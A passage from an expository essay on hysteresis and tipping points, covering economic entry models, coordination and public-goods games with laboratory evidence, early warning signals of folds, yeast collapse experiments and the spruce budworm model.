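If the price rises from 1 to 1.5 and then falls back to 1, a firm that was idle at the start will be active at the end, even though it has made no mistake at any stage. Dixit found that this effect is significant even when the sunk costs are small. In the table, an entry cost of 0.4 adds only 0.01 a year to the firm's costs, yet it keeps the two triggers 0.30 apart.

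Noise narrows the loop in the cusp but widens it in Dixit's model. In the cusp, random pushes on the state carry the system over the ridge early. In Dixit's model, the firm anticipates random movements in the price and waits. Steadier conditions would therefore make behaviour easier to reverse in the firm's case and harder in the cusp's, so it helps to know which kind of loop is present when trying to reverse a change.

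Switching costs do not always make an agent slow to leave. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, models a firm deciding whether to invest in a research project whose outcome it can't predict. As in Dixit's model, the firm waits until the project is past the ordinary break-even point before investing. But it may abandon the project before it falls to the ordinary exit point, sometimes while the expected profit is still positive. A sunk cost is therefore a reason to look for a hysteresis loop, but the loop's width depends on other features of the decision.

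### Lag without hysteresis

A loop on a graph can also appear when there is only one resting state. Diener and Poston, in *On the Perfect Delay Convention or the Revolt of the Slaved Variables*, note that in most systems of this kind the state approaches a fixed minimum exponentially, then ask how the state varies when the minimum moves. In the simplest case, a single minimum moves at a steady speed and the state follows a little way behind.

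With b = −3 there is one valley for every value of a, and at a = 0 its floor is at x = 0. If a rises by 1 per time unit, x does not reach zero until a is about 0.33. If a falls at the same speed, x does not reach zero until a is about −0.33. This lag produces a loop about 0.67 wide in the record, where the value of x at a given a depends on the direction of travel. A sweep ten times slower gives a loop a tenth as wide, and a sufficiently slow one gives no visible loop.

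In the b = 3 cusp without noise, by contrast, the distance between the two jumps never falls below 4, however slow the sweep. The jumps are about 4.15 apart at a sweep rate of 0.01 per time unit and about 4.03 apart at 0.001. The distance exceeds 4 because the state takes some time to move away after its valley has vanished.

Berglund and Gentz (2001), in *The effect of additive noise on dynamical hysteresis*, define hysteresis by this contrast. A noise-free system has hysteresis if, when a is swept repeatedly up and down, the state x does not settle onto a single continuous curve against a as the sweep speed approaches zero. They measure the loop by its area, which shrinks to zero in proportion to the speed if there is no jump but approaches a fixed value if there are jumps. For the cusp, that value is 3/2 when b = 1 and 13.5 when b = 3.

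### The two-way sweep

Experimenters can distinguish hysteresis from lag by raising the control parameter past the jump, lowering it until the original behaviour returns, and recording both thresholds. They repeat the sweep at several speeds, plot the gap between the thresholds against speed, and extend the line to zero speed. A gap that falls to zero indicates lag, and one that levels off above zero indicates hysteresis.

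A sweep must go far enough to reveal hysteresis. Berglund and Gentz show that if the control turns back before reaching a fold, the area of the hysteresis loop shrinks to nothing even though there are two valleys throughout. In the b = 3 cusp, a sweep between −1.5 and 1.5 would keep a noise-free state in whichever valley it started in. The experimenter would see a smooth, reversible response and could miss the second valley. Comparing systems that started in different valleys would reveal it, because the two groups would never come together.

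In *Dynamic hysteresis at a noisy saddle-node shows power-law scaling but nonuniversal exponent*, Kundu, Patel and colleagues (2023) ran a thorough version of the test on a thin film of neodymium nickelate, which conducts electricity like a metal when warm and becomes an insulator when cold. The film became an insulator at around 145 kelvin on cooling and a metal again at around 160 kelvin on heating. They changed the temperature at rates from 0.2 to 50 kelvin a minute, and the two transitions were further apart at faster rates.

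In a noise-free cusp, the extra area that sweep speed adds to the hysteresis loop grows as the 2/3 power of the speed, so a sweep eight times slower cuts it to a quarter. In the film, the power was only about 0.3. Simulations by Kundu and colleagues suggested that noise was the reason. When they added noise to the cusp's equation of motion, the loop narrowed and the power fell, to as little as 0.2 at the strongest noise they tried. At that power, a sweep eight times slower still leaves about two-thirds of the extra area.

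Noise therefore makes it hard to judge where the line will level off. Kundu and colleagues report that their estimate of the power was very sensitive to the values they chose for the two transition temperatures at zero speed, because real transitions are never perfectly sharp. Berglund and Gentz found that, above a certain noise level, the typical loop area depends mainly on the noise and is somewhat smaller than the noise-free value. A loop that levels off is good evidence of hysteresis on the time scale of the experiment, but it is not a measurement of the distance between the folds. In a noisy system, much slower sweeps might narrow the loop further, as in the table for σ = 0.5.

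The test can also err in the other direction when the symmetry is exact. *Effect of additive noise on bifurcation delay* describes a case in which the state stays near an equilibrium long after that equilibrium has become unstable, however slow the sweep. In the cusp, this happens when a is exactly zero and b rises from −1. The state x = 0 becomes unstable at b = 0, but by then the system is so close to zero that, without noise, it does not leave until b is about 1. On the way back, it follows one of the outer valleys all the way to b = 0. The loop stays open even at low sweep speeds, although x = 0 is unstable throughout it. Even slight noise shortens the delay, because it keeps the system from staying so close to zero.

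Learning can also affect the results when the subjects are people. If everyone does the fast sweeps first and the slow ones last, the hysteresis loop may narrow because of practice rather than the change in speed. Using different people at each speed, or varying the order, would separate the two effects.

A simpler check is to stop the sweep partway and wait. In the b = −3 landscape, two systems that reach a = 0 from opposite directions will be almost indistinguishable within two time units. In the b = 3 landscape with σ = 0.5, they will typically stay apart for tens of millions of time units. Two of Dixit's firms, one active and one idle, will also stay that way as long as the price remains at 1. Refunding the entry cost would bring the idle firm into the market, but it would not affect an agent that was idle because it had never looked beyond the ridge.

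## Whether cooperation returns in games when conditions are restored

Unlike a firm that can take the market price as given when deciding whether to enter, people deciding whether to cooperate have to guess what others will do, and cooperating often benefits them only if enough others cooperate too. A group may therefore stay uncooperative after the old conditions return, even though all its members would gain by changing together. In models, whether cooperation returns depends mainly on how much one player's cooperation adds to the value of another's. In laboratory experiments, people have resumed cooperating more often than the simplest models predict.

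### Players who usually choose the better action

The usual prediction for a game is a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing their own action alone. It assumes that players never make mistakes. In 1995 the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey relaxed that assumption with the quantal response equilibrium, whose players choose better actions more often but not always. In its most common form, a player with two actions chooses the first with probability

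1/(1 + exp(−λΔ))

Here Δ is the first action's average payoff minus the second's, given how the others behave, and λ is the rationality parameter. When λ is zero, the player picks each action half the time. When λΔ is 1, the player picks the first action 73 per cent of the time, and when it is 3, 95 per cent. Play is in equilibrium when every player responds in this way to the probabilities the others actually use. As λ grows without limit, mistakes disappear and these equilibria approach Nash equilibria.

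In this model of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation declines as players become more rational (as λ rises) and always recovers when λ falls. *Singularities and Catastrophes in Economics* (Harré, Harris and McCallum, 2019) gives a version in which two players lose 1 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect, while a lone defector loses nothing and a lone cooperator loses 3. Defecting is better by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so each cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(λ)), which is 50 per cent at λ = 0, 12 per cent at λ = 2 and 2 per cent at λ = 4. Each value of λ has only one equilibrium, so cooperation changes smoothly and returns along the same path. It returns only because less rational players mistakenly cooperate more often.

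Hysteresis requires a game in which cooperating becomes more attractive as the other player becomes more likely to cooperate. When λ is high enough, such coordination games can have three quantal response equilibria, two stable and one unstable between them, and a stable equilibrium can vanish at a fold. Harré and colleagues warn against treating these games as ordinary catastrophe models, because a quantal response equilibrium has a separate equation for each player, and the equations may not all derive from a single potential.

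### A temporary loss of rationality

Wolpert, Harré and colleagues showed in *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2012) that lowering players' rationality and then restoring it can leave them at a different equilibrium. One of their examples is the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two people want to do something together but prefer different activities. The researchers plotted each player's expected payoff against both players' rationality. The plotted surface has folds, so a gradual fall in one player's rationality can make both players jump abruptly to another equilibrium.

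A player's rationality, λ, is hard to change on purpose, but it appears in the formula only multiplied by the player's payoffs. A 50 per cent tax, which halves the payoffs, therefore has the same effect on behaviour as halving the player's rationality. Wolpert and colleagues found that a government could gradually raise taxes and then return them to their original rates, leaving both players better off than before. Some sequences of tax changes benefit both players at every step. In another, one player loses at first and might demand compensation, which the government could finance with a bond that both players repay at the end.

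The same folds can make a loss permanent. If the players are at a good equilibrium near the edge of a fold, a small disturbance may push them over the edge, and slowly restoring their rationality will not return them to the sheet they left. Wolpert and colleagues suggest that a society might be better off staying away from such edges, even if that lowers its total payoff. Their argument is purely mathematical and assumes the delay convention.

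Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give a numerical example with two players who learn by Q-learning. If both choose their first action, player 1 receives 10 and player 2 receives 2. If both choose their second, they receive 5 and 4 respectively, and if their choices don't match, they receive nothing. Each player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and favours the better action to a degree set by a temperature, T, the inverse of λ. The smooth form of Q-learning settles at a quantal response equilibrium.

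Let x be the probability that player 1 chooses the first action. With temperatures of 1 for player 1 and 2 for player 2, one equilibrium is at x = 0.05. Yang and colleagues start there, raise player 1's temperature until only one equilibrium remains, and then lower it back to 1. x ends at 0.997 instead of returning to 0.05. Their equations imply that the original equilibrium vanishes when player 1's temperature passes about 1.51, when x has risen only to 0.26. If the temperature had risen only to 1.4, x would have returned to 0.05 once the temperature was back at 1.

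Yang and colleagues judge outcomes by the players' total payoff, which rises from about 7.5 to 8.7. The outcome improves by that measure, even though only player 1 gains, with a payoff that rises from 4.2 to 7.3 while player 2's falls from 3.3 to 1.5.

Temporarily increasing exploration hurts both players in a Stag Hunt. Two hunters receive 3 each if both hunt a stag and 1.5 each if both hunt hares. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while the other gets 2. Leonardos and Piliouras (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning*, simulated a pair of Q-learners that started by hunting stags. As the learners explored more, choosing more randomly, the stag-hunting equilibrium disappeared at a fold. When exploration fell back to zero, both learners hunted hares and did not return to stags. Enough exploration by just one learner can cause this.

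Leonardos and Piliouras also showed that in two-player, two-action coordination games where both players prefer the same outcome, a long enough spell of exploration leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this is the equilibrium where both players choose the action with the higher average payoff against a partner who decides by coin toss. Here that average is 1.75 for hunting hares and 1.5 for hunting stags, so the hunters end up hunting hares. When the outcome both players prefer is also risk-dominant, exploration moves them from the worse outcome to the better one. Depending on the payoffs, the gain or loss can be arbitrarily large. In the Battle of the Sexes, where the players prefer different outcomes, whether the change lasts depends on when and how much each player explores.

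### Two players and the price of effort

A single equation can show both kinds of change, in costs and in rationality, in Julian Romero's minimum-effort game (*The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, 2011). Each player chooses high or low effort. Everyone benefits according to the lowest effort in the group, as on an assembly line that moves at the speed of its slowest worker, and pays c for each unit of their own effort.

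With two players, choosing high effort gains (1 − c) times the gap between the effort levels if the other player does the same, and loses c times that gap otherwise. If σ is the chance that the other player chooses high effort, the average advantage of high effort is the gap times (σ − c). Let k be the rationality parameter multiplied by the gap. When both players behave alike,

σ = 1/(1 + exp(−k(σ − c)))

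Romero's working paper prints the exponent with the wrong sign in one place, but the derivation in its appendix gives this form.

Solving for c is easier than solving for σ:

c = σ − (1/k) ln[σ/(1 − σ)]

A fold occurs where this curve turns back on itself, which requires σ(1 − σ) = 1/k. The left side never exceeds ¼, so folds occur only when k is above 4. At k = 8, they lie at σ ≈ 0.85 and σ ≈ 0.15, where the costs are about 0.63 and 0.37.

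| Cost c | σ while the cost rises | σ while the cost falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| 0.4 | 0.991 | 0.063 |
| 0.5 | 0.979 | 0.021 |
| 0.6 | 0.937 | 0.009 |
| 0.7 | 0.004 | 0.004 |

High effort persists until the cost reaches 0.63, then collapses. Lowering the cost to 0.6, or even 0.4, does not restore it, and it returns only when the cost falls below 0.37. These numbers depend on the delay convention, which Romero states as an explicit assumption. In an earlier thesis, *Essays on Cooperation and Coordination* (2010), Romero also distinguishes the S-shaped curve, which requires only sufficiently rational players, from hysteresis, which requires further assumptions.

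Close to σ = ½ the equation reduces to the cubic of the cusp. If u is σ − ½, then to a good approximation

u³ − (3/16)(k − 4)u − (3/16)k(½ − c) = 0

The splitting factor is therefore 3(k − 4)/16, and the normal factor is 3k(½ − c)/16. Rationality determines whether two stable levels of effort can coexist, while cost mostly determines which is favoured. The roles of rationality and cost follow from the rules of the game, unlike those of the dog's rage and fear.

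### Changing rationality instead of the cost

The cost now stays at 0.55 while k falls slowly from 8 to zero and then rises back to 8. Both players start out very likely to choose high effort.

| k | σ while rationality falls | σ while rationality rises |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.965 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.876 | 0.046 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

As the players' rationality, k, falls, each makes more mistakes, which makes high effort riskier for the other. The probability of high effort, σ, is still 0.76 when the high-effort equilibrium vanishes at k ≈ 5.49. It then drops to about 0.07. As k falls further, σ rises gradually towards one half, but only because the players choose increasingly at random. When k rises again, σ falls smoothly to 0.013.

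In this game, lowering rationality causes the jump, but raising it from zero does not. Further changes in k will not bring high effort back, because at c = 0.55 the low-effort equilibrium exists for every value of k. The players are like a lake that stays murky after all outside phosphorus has stopped. They could still recover if the cost were temporarily cut to below 0.37, or if something, perhaps a credible promise, briefly made each of them expect high effort from the other with a probability above about 0.60.

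At a cost of 0.45 the result is reversed, and players who begin at low effort (σ = 0.035) end at σ = 0.987 after the same fall and recovery in rationality. The direction changes at c = ½, where high and low effort give equal payoffs against a partner who is equally likely to choose either, so it agrees with Leonardos and Piliouras's result. The Stag Hunt above has the same equation as Romero's game, with a cost of 0.6 and k = 2.5λ.

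Whether making players less rational helps restore cooperation therefore depends on the game, for both people and AI systems. Cooperation rises as rationality falls in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the minimum-effort game with costs above one half, lowering rationality can destroy cooperation that was otherwise stable.

### Groups of four in the laboratory

Romero tested the cost prediction on 128 undergraduates at Purdue University, who played 60 rounds in 32 fixed groups of four. A high effort was worth 6 dollars and a low effort 1.50, before costs. For half of the groups, the cost rose in small steps from −0.05 to 1.05 and then fell again. For the other half, it fell from 1.05 to −0.05 and then rose again. Whatever the others do, high effort pays better when the cost is negative, and low effort pays better when the cost is above 1. After each round, people learned only whether the whole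 group had chosen high effort.

Each group faced a cost of 0.5 for three rounds on the way out and three on the way back, which gives 48 group results for each pass.

| Order of costs | Pass through 0.5 | Groups reaching high effort | Individuals choosing high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | Rising, rounds 16–18 | 41 of 48 (85%) | 88% |
| Low, high, low | Falling, rounds 45–47 | 27 of 48 (56%) | 71% |
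| High, low, high | Falling, rounds 19–21 | 6 of 48 (13%) | 35% |
| High, low, high | Rising, rounds 45–47 | 33 of 48 (69%) | 72% |

Two results match what a hysteresis loop would produce. On the first pass, groups reached high effort 85 per cent of the time if their costs had risen to 0.5 and 13 per cent of the time if their costs had fallen to it, a difference that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.000085). After a temporary cut in cost, the 13 per cent rose to 69 per cent when the cost returned to 0.5 (p = 0.0016).

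The second row fits less well. These groups had been through costs above 1, where high effort is never profitable, and a model in which only the current equilibrium matters would predict that they stayed at low effort when the cost returned to 0.5. Their success rate should then have been close to the 13 per cent of the groups that had started at 1.05, but it was 56 per cent. The obvious difference is that they had already succeeded together for many rounds. Cooperation therefore did return in many of these groups when the cost came back down, though less often than it had occurred at first, and the evidence for that shortfall is fairly weak (p = 0.045).

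People also kept choosing high effort for longer than one would expect. At a cost of 0.99, low effort guaranteed 2 cents. High effort paid 6 cents if all four chose it and lost 4.44 dollars if anyone else did not. Even so, 42 of the 64 people in the groups with rising costs chose high effort. A small chance that one person would defect should have deterred them, unless they had come to trust the particular people in their group.

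The two-player thresholds do not apply to these four-player groups. The advantage of high effort here depends on σ³ − c, because all three of the other players must choose it. Hysteresis then needs a k of only about 3.2, but both thresholds are lower than with two players. At k = 8 they are about 0.49 and 0.11, so high effort should already have collapsed at a cost of 0.5. Either the students behaved as though k were higher, or the equation leaves out something that helped them sustain high effort.

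There are three reasons to be cautious about Romero's results. Romero changed the cost at only one speed, so the experiment can't separate hysteresis from lag, which would require comparing slow and fast sweeps. The significance tests for the two changes within groups were designed for independent samples, but the same groups supplied both sets of results. Finally, because each group stayed together, a person could choose high effort at a loss in one round to encourage the others in the next, and the one-round equation doesn't include this motive.

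### Temporary bonuses and growing groups

An earlier experiment, reported in Brandts and Cooper's *A Change Would Do You Good* (2004), varied the bonus for effort instead of its cost. It put students in Barcelona and Cleveland into 58 "firms" of four. Each student chose how many of 40 hours to spend working hard, in steps of ten. Each of those hours cost the student 5 units, and everyone in the firm received B units for each hour chosen by the member who chose the fewest. In Romero's terms the cost c is 5/B, so bonuses of 6, 10 and 14 correspond to costs of 0.83, 0.5 and 0.36.

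For the first ten rounds the bonus was 6. At that level, a student who went from no hours to ten lost 50 units if anyone failed to follow and gained only 10 if everyone did, so the move raised expected earnings only if each of the other three was more than about 94 per cent likely to make it too. By the tenth round, 45 of the 58 firms had a minimum of zero. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 in 48 firms, and 33 of these had a higher minimum ten rounds later. Firms whose bonus stayed at 6 did not improve, so pausing and restarting the game was not enough on its own.

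For ten firms, the bonus rose from 6 to 14 and then returned to 6. Eight of them had a minimum above zero when the bonus was cut. Four of these eight still had the same minimum near the end or regained it after a dip, and the other four settled at a lower one. The average fell sharply but stayed above its level in the first ten rounds. In another set of firms, where the bonus fell from 14 only to 10, the average minimum rose. In the version published in 2006, Brandts and Cooper describe the effect of such cuts as small, but this understates the fall in the ten firms whose bonus returned to 6.

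After the cut, a firm's recovery depended on how the members who had not reduced their hours reacted. The others raised their hours again if these members kept theirs steady, but cooperation declined if they cut their own in the next round. Unlike Romero's subjects, the students in this experiment could see all four members' choices, so they could tell one laggard from a general collapse.

This is not good evidence for the fold in the quantal response equation. If the bonus worked by removing the low-effort equilibrium, a larger rise should free at least as many firms, but a bonus of 14 did no better than a bonus of 8. Among firms that had been stuck at zero, everyone was working the full 40 hours by round 20 in 7 of the 24 firms given a bonus of 14, compared with 8 of the 14 firms given a smaller one. Brandts and Cooper think the rise worked as a signal to all four members that this was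 the moment to try again. They fitted a quantal response model and two learning models to the data, and none reproduced the strong response. Recovery was somewhat less likely when firms had spent twenty rounds at the low bonus instead of ten, apparently because the first people to try harder gave up sooner.

A group's past size can similarly affect whether its members coordinate. According to Romero's account of a 2006 study by Roberto Weber, groups that began with a few people and grew gradually to twelve could coordinate on high effort, whereas groups that began with twelve never did. In the minimum-effort equation, high effort collapses at a lower effort cost in larger groups, so a group that grows slowly may sustain high effort at a size where it could not have established it. But growth alone does not show a hysteresis loop. An experimenter would also have to shrink a group that had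 failed and see how small it had to become before high effort returned.

### Punishment in simulated populations

Punishment can make cooperation both harder to lose and harder to recover. Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, studied a game in which each of five players may put one unit into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally. A contributor gets back r/5 of their unit, so contributing benefits the individual only when r is above 5, although it benefits the group whenever r is above 1.

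Players may also fine those who contribute nothing, at some cost to themselves. Let d be the share of non-contributors and π the chance that a contributor punishes. With the main settings in the paper, the average advantage of contributing is

r/5 − 1 + 0.8π(1 − d) − 0.2πd

The third term is the fines that non-contributors pay, which are heavy when contributors are common. The last term is what contributors spend on punishing, which grows as non-contributors become more common. If contributors punish half the time, a population made up almost entirely of contributors can resist a few defectors whenever r is above 3, but a population of almost all defectors can resist a few contributors until r reaches 5.5. Between those values, both states are stable. Without punishment, π is zero and both thresholds are 5, so the equation can't produce a hysteresis loop.

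Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players who passed their probabilities of contributing and punishing to their offspring, with occasional mutations. Players with higher payoffs left more offspring. The researchers slowly raised r, then lowered it, and averaged the results of 100 runs. With punishment, contributing collapsed when r fell to about 4.15, but a population of defectors persisted well past that value when r rose. A narrower hysteresis loop also appeared without punishment. The equation has only one threshold in that case, so this loop may be a lag in a population that needs many generations to adapt.

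In the simulation, cooperation can also collapse without any change in r. Once nearly everyone contributes, there is hardly anyone to punish, so natural selection no longer maintains the tendency to punish, π. It then drifts, and if it drifts low enough, defectors can return. This could matter in real groups, although people can decide to start punishing again when trouble appears, while the simulated players inherit their behaviour and cannot.

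### Networks, and a decline that reverses

When players meet only their neighbours, cooperation may return reliably unless it has almost died out. In *Cooperation in changing environments*, Gracia-Lázaro, Floría and colleagues (2013) simulated a form of the Prisoner's Dilemma on networks of 120,000 players, who sometimes copied a neighbour with a higher payoff. The researchers slowly raised and lowered the temptation to defect, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator.

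On networks where every player had the same number of neighbours, cooperation always returned along the path by which it had left. On random networks where the number varied, it took a different path back, a pattern called hysteresis, only when the researchers pushed cooperation to within about 0.2 per cent of vanishing or taking over completely before reversing the change in conditions. Among networks where a few players had very many connections, only about 5 per cent showed strong hysteresis at first. When the researchers prevented either strategy from dying out, so that they could push closer to the extremes, all 100 of the networks they tried showed it.

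The loop arises because cooperators cluster. When nearly everyone cooperates, they form one huge cluster that resists invasion as temptation rises. After cooperation nearly dies out, only a tiny cluster is left, and it grows slowly at its edges when temptation falls again. The same level of temptation can therefore support very different amounts of cooperation, depending on whether a large cluster is breaking up or a small one is growing. It is doubtful how far this applies to people, since Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues cite a finding that network shape made no difference when people played the Prisoner's Dilemma.

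Even two stable outcomes under the same conditions do not guarantee a loop. In a model by Chen, Zhang and Li (2026), in *Cooperation Dynamics with Environmental Feedback*, the payoffs themselves change with the share of cooperators, x. With one of the paper's sets of payoffs, the rule of motion is

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(2x − 1)(1 − (T − 2)x)

where T is now the temptation to defect. A population that starts with more than half cooperating, and always contains a few defectors, goes to nearly full cooperation while T is below 3. As T rises from 3 to 4, the stable share slides down smoothly as 1/(T − 2), reaching two-thirds at T = 3.5 and one half at T = 4, where it stays. Lowering T takes the population back up through the same values. But a population that starts below one half while T is under 4 loses its cooperators altogether, and once they have almost gone, no change in T will bring them back.

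## Whether a coming jump can be detected in advance

Detecting a jump in advance is useful because restoring the old conditions may not restore the old state. Ecologists and climate scientists have worked on this since the early 2000s. They use the fold and other bifurcations without Thom's classification, and they call the thresholds tipping points. Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024), in *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, credit a 2009 review led by Marten Scheffer with popularising the search for "early warning signals", although Gilmore's catastrophe flags had included the main ones decades earlier. Most of the signals are based on critical slowing down, in which a system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a fold.

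### Why recovery slows near a fold

Suppose a small shock moves the state a distance y from the valley floor. Close to the floor, the slope of the landscape is V″y, so

dy/dt = −V″y

and the disturbance shrinks exponentially at the rate V″. At a fold the curvature V″ is zero, so the recovery rate must fall to zero as the fold approaches.

Real systems receive small random shocks all the time, so an observer need not deliver any. If the shocks have strength σ, they add σ² to the variance of y in each unit of time, while recovery removes 2V″ times the variance. The two balance when the variance is σ²/(2V″). The correlation between measurements taken a time τ apart, called the autocorrelation, is then exp(−V″τ). As V″ falls, the fluctuations grow and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. The table gives the values for the lower branch of the b = 3 cusp.

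| a | Recovery rate V″ | Time to lose half a disturbance | Variance, relative to a = 0 | Autocorrelation over 0.5 time units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.12 | 1.0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 0.17 | 1.5 | 0.13 |
| 1.9 | 1.16 | 0.60 | 5.2 | 0.56 |
| 1.99 | 0.35 | 2.0 | 17 | 0.84 |

Most of the drop in the recovery rate comes late. Halfway from a = 0 to the fold, the rate has fallen by only a third, and near the fold it is about 3.5√(2 − a). The formulas also assume weak noise. At a = 1.99 the ridge is only 0.12 from the valley floor, so all but very slight noise would already have carried the state across.

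### Collapsing yeast

Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012), in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point*, tested the theory on a system whose fold they had located by experiment. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their walls, so each cell feeds its neighbours, and a sparse population grows more slowly than a moderately dense one. Every day the researchers moved a small part of each population into fresh sugar solution. At a dilution factor of 750, they kept one part in 750, so raising the factor acts like raising the death rate.

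At dilution factors between 500 and 1,600, yeast populations that started above a critical density settled at a stable level, and those that started below it died out. As the dilution factor rose, the stable level and the critical density moved closer together, as a stable and an unstable equilibrium do before a fold bifurcation. The narrower gap made the yeast more vulnerable to shocks. After a day of exposure to salt, populations at low dilution factors recovered, while those at higher ones went extinct.

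The researchers then followed at least 46 replicate populations at each factor for five days. As the fold approached, the standard deviation of population density more than doubled, and the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) rose more than fourfold. Both began to climb at a factor of about 1,000, well before the fold. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated grew from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, a measure of lopsidedness that some researchers had proposed as another signal, showed no systematic change.

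This is strong evidence that slowing down happens before a real fold and that researchers can measure it. But Dai and colleagues had dozens of copies of the same population under fixed conditions. A fishery has only one history, and its conditions keep changing. Jeff Gore, who led the work, told MIT News that a fold is a reasonable explanation for sudden changes in the wild but very hard to prove there.

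### Warnings found after the event

Outside the laboratory, researchers have mostly looked for warnings in the records of systems already known to have jumped. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, showed how this can mislead. They simulated populations that could collapse by chance, with no bifurcation approaching. In those that did collapse, variance and autocorrelation still tended to rise beforehand. The prosecutor's fallacy is to confuse how often innocent people match the evidence with how often people who match it are innocent. Researchers make a similar mistake if they use how often an indicator rose before known collapses to judge how often a rise will be followed by one.

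The ecologist J. M. Drake suggested that the pattern might still help forecast chance collapses. In reply, Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, simulated a system with a single valley and no second state to jump to. They selected the runs in which the state had wandered unusually far from the valley floor and found the same rise in autocorrelation and variance. A state that happens to travel a long way must take many steps in the same direction, which raises both measures, so the rise is part of the excursion itself. Such excursions are also quick, so even a genuine signal would leave little time to act.

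Selection also affects how to read the field's success rate. Dakos and colleagues found 229 papers that had applied early warning signals to real data. Of these, 67.8 per cent reported success, 3.4 per cent reported failure, and the rest were mixed or inconclusive. They treat the success rate with caution because most of the studies examined jumps already known to have happened, many of the others used simple laboratory systems, and positive results are more likely to be published.

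Replicated experiments such as the yeast study avoid the problem, because the researchers choose the populations before anyone knows which will collapse. The problem is harder to avoid in studies of people. Depression is one of the systems in Dakos and colleagues' review, and relapse looks like a natural candidate for a fold. But one patient's record, such as that of the person who relapsed while coming off an antidepressant, cannot show how often the same signals appear in patients who stay well. How often patients rate their mood also matters. If a low mood normally fades at a rate of 1 per day and the rate then halves, the correlation between daily ratings rises from 0.37 to 0.61. The correlation between weekly ratings rises only from 0.001 to 0.03, which is too small a change to detect.

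### Jumps without warning, and warnings without a jump

In *Tipping points in complex ecological systems*, Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues (2026) describe several ways a system can jump without gradually approaching a fold. One large shock or steady noise can push it out of its stable state. Conditions can also change so fast that the system can't keep up as its stable state shifts. Or a system can drift for a long time in what looks like a stable state, then leave it with no recent change in conditions. According to the review, existing methods deal almost exclusively with the gradual approach to a fold under weak noise.

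Noise can make a system jump before it reaches a fold. In the b = 3 cusp with σ = 0.5, half the systems had jumped by a = 1.5 when a took 100 time units to rise by 1, and by a = 0.7 when it took 100,000. The recovery rates at those points are still about 2.8 and 4.7, and in the slower case the variance would have risen by less than a third since a = 0. Slower change gives an observer more time to take measurements, but it also gives noise more time to cause a jump at a lower value of a, where the warning signal is weaker.

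In some models the indicators move the wrong way. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, describe a population with chaotic fluctuations whose variance decreases as predation pushes it towards sudden extinction. In another model, which divides a population into juveniles and adults, the signal appears only in the number of juveniles, and only when the random disturbances affect them directly.

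False alarms are just as easy to produce. When b is −0.3, the cusp has one valley at every value of a, so the state never jumps. Yet as a rises from −1 to 0, the recovery rate falls from 2.7 to 0.3, about the same as at a = 1.99 in the b = 3 cusp. The rate climbs again as a rises past 0, but until then an observer cannot tell from it whether a jump or a steep, reversible change is coming.

Changes in the noise or the instruments can also look like slowing down. Doubling σ quadruples the variance without changing V″. Dakos and colleagues point out that a more accurate satellite sensor raises the autocorrelation of a vegetation record because it removes random error. It also lowers the variance, so if the two indicators move in opposite directions, an analyst has reason to suspect the equipment.

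### The spruce budworm

The spruce budworm, a moth whose larvae eat balsam fir in eastern Canada, was one of the first ecological cases for catastrophe theory. According to Jones, the insect stays extremely rare for 40 to 70 years, then its numbers grow by a factor of 100,000 or more within three or four years. After another four or five years of heavy feeding, most of the mature trees are dead, the budworm becomes rare again, and young firs grow up in the gaps.

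Jones treated the density of larvae as the state and the amount of foliage as a slowly changing control. A 1978 model by Ludwig and colleagues, which Boettiger and colleagues cite as an early example of predicting a possible shift from knowledge of the species involved, gives a mechanism. With its constants set to convenient values, the equation for the insects is

dN/dt = N(1 − N/20) − (1/m) × N²/(1 + N²)

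Here N is the number of larvae per branch in suitable units, and m is the maturity of the forest. The last term represents predation by birds, which eat more larvae as they become common, up to a limit. A mature forest has more branches, so the same number of birds take fewer larvae from each.

The low state disappears at a fold when m passes about 0.53, and N rises from about 1 to 18. The outbreak ends when the loss of foliage has brought m below about 0.20. Between those values the forest can have few insects or many, and the model makes specific predictions about how to control them:

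- Thinning the trees to keep m below 0.53 prevents an outbreak from starting by itself. But at m = 0.5 the ridge is at twice the resting density, so moths arriving from elsewhere can still set one off.
- Spraying works for good only if it takes N below the ridge. At m = 0.4, early in an outbreak, that means killing 86 per cent of the larvae. By the time m has dropped to 0.25, killing 64 per cent is enough.
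- Spraying that falls short of the ridge keeps the trees alive, and so keeps the outbreak supplied with food. Jones thought that much of eastern Canada was in this position in 1975, with an outbreak ready to resume whenever control was relaxed.

The model also predicts that recovery slows as m rises. In units of the insect's own growth rate, the recovery rate is 0.81 at m = 0.3, 0.63 at m = 0.4 and 0.30 at m = 0.5. A forester would have to detect this decline from a few dozen yearly counts of an insect that is hard to find, and the rate would fall most steeply over the last few counts.

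Jones's evidence for the fold was the history of outbreaks and a detailed computer simulation, which other researchers had built for a different purpose but which turned out to have the same folded structure. Neither tests in the field whether there are two stable states. Outbreaks could also recur because predators and parasites multiply too late to stop one and then die back, a cycle that doesn't require a second stable state. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to start budworm populations at different densities in stands of the same maturity, as Dai and colleagues did with different densities in test tubes, and look for a critical density below which populations die back and above which they grow into outbreaks.

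### Thresholds in field data

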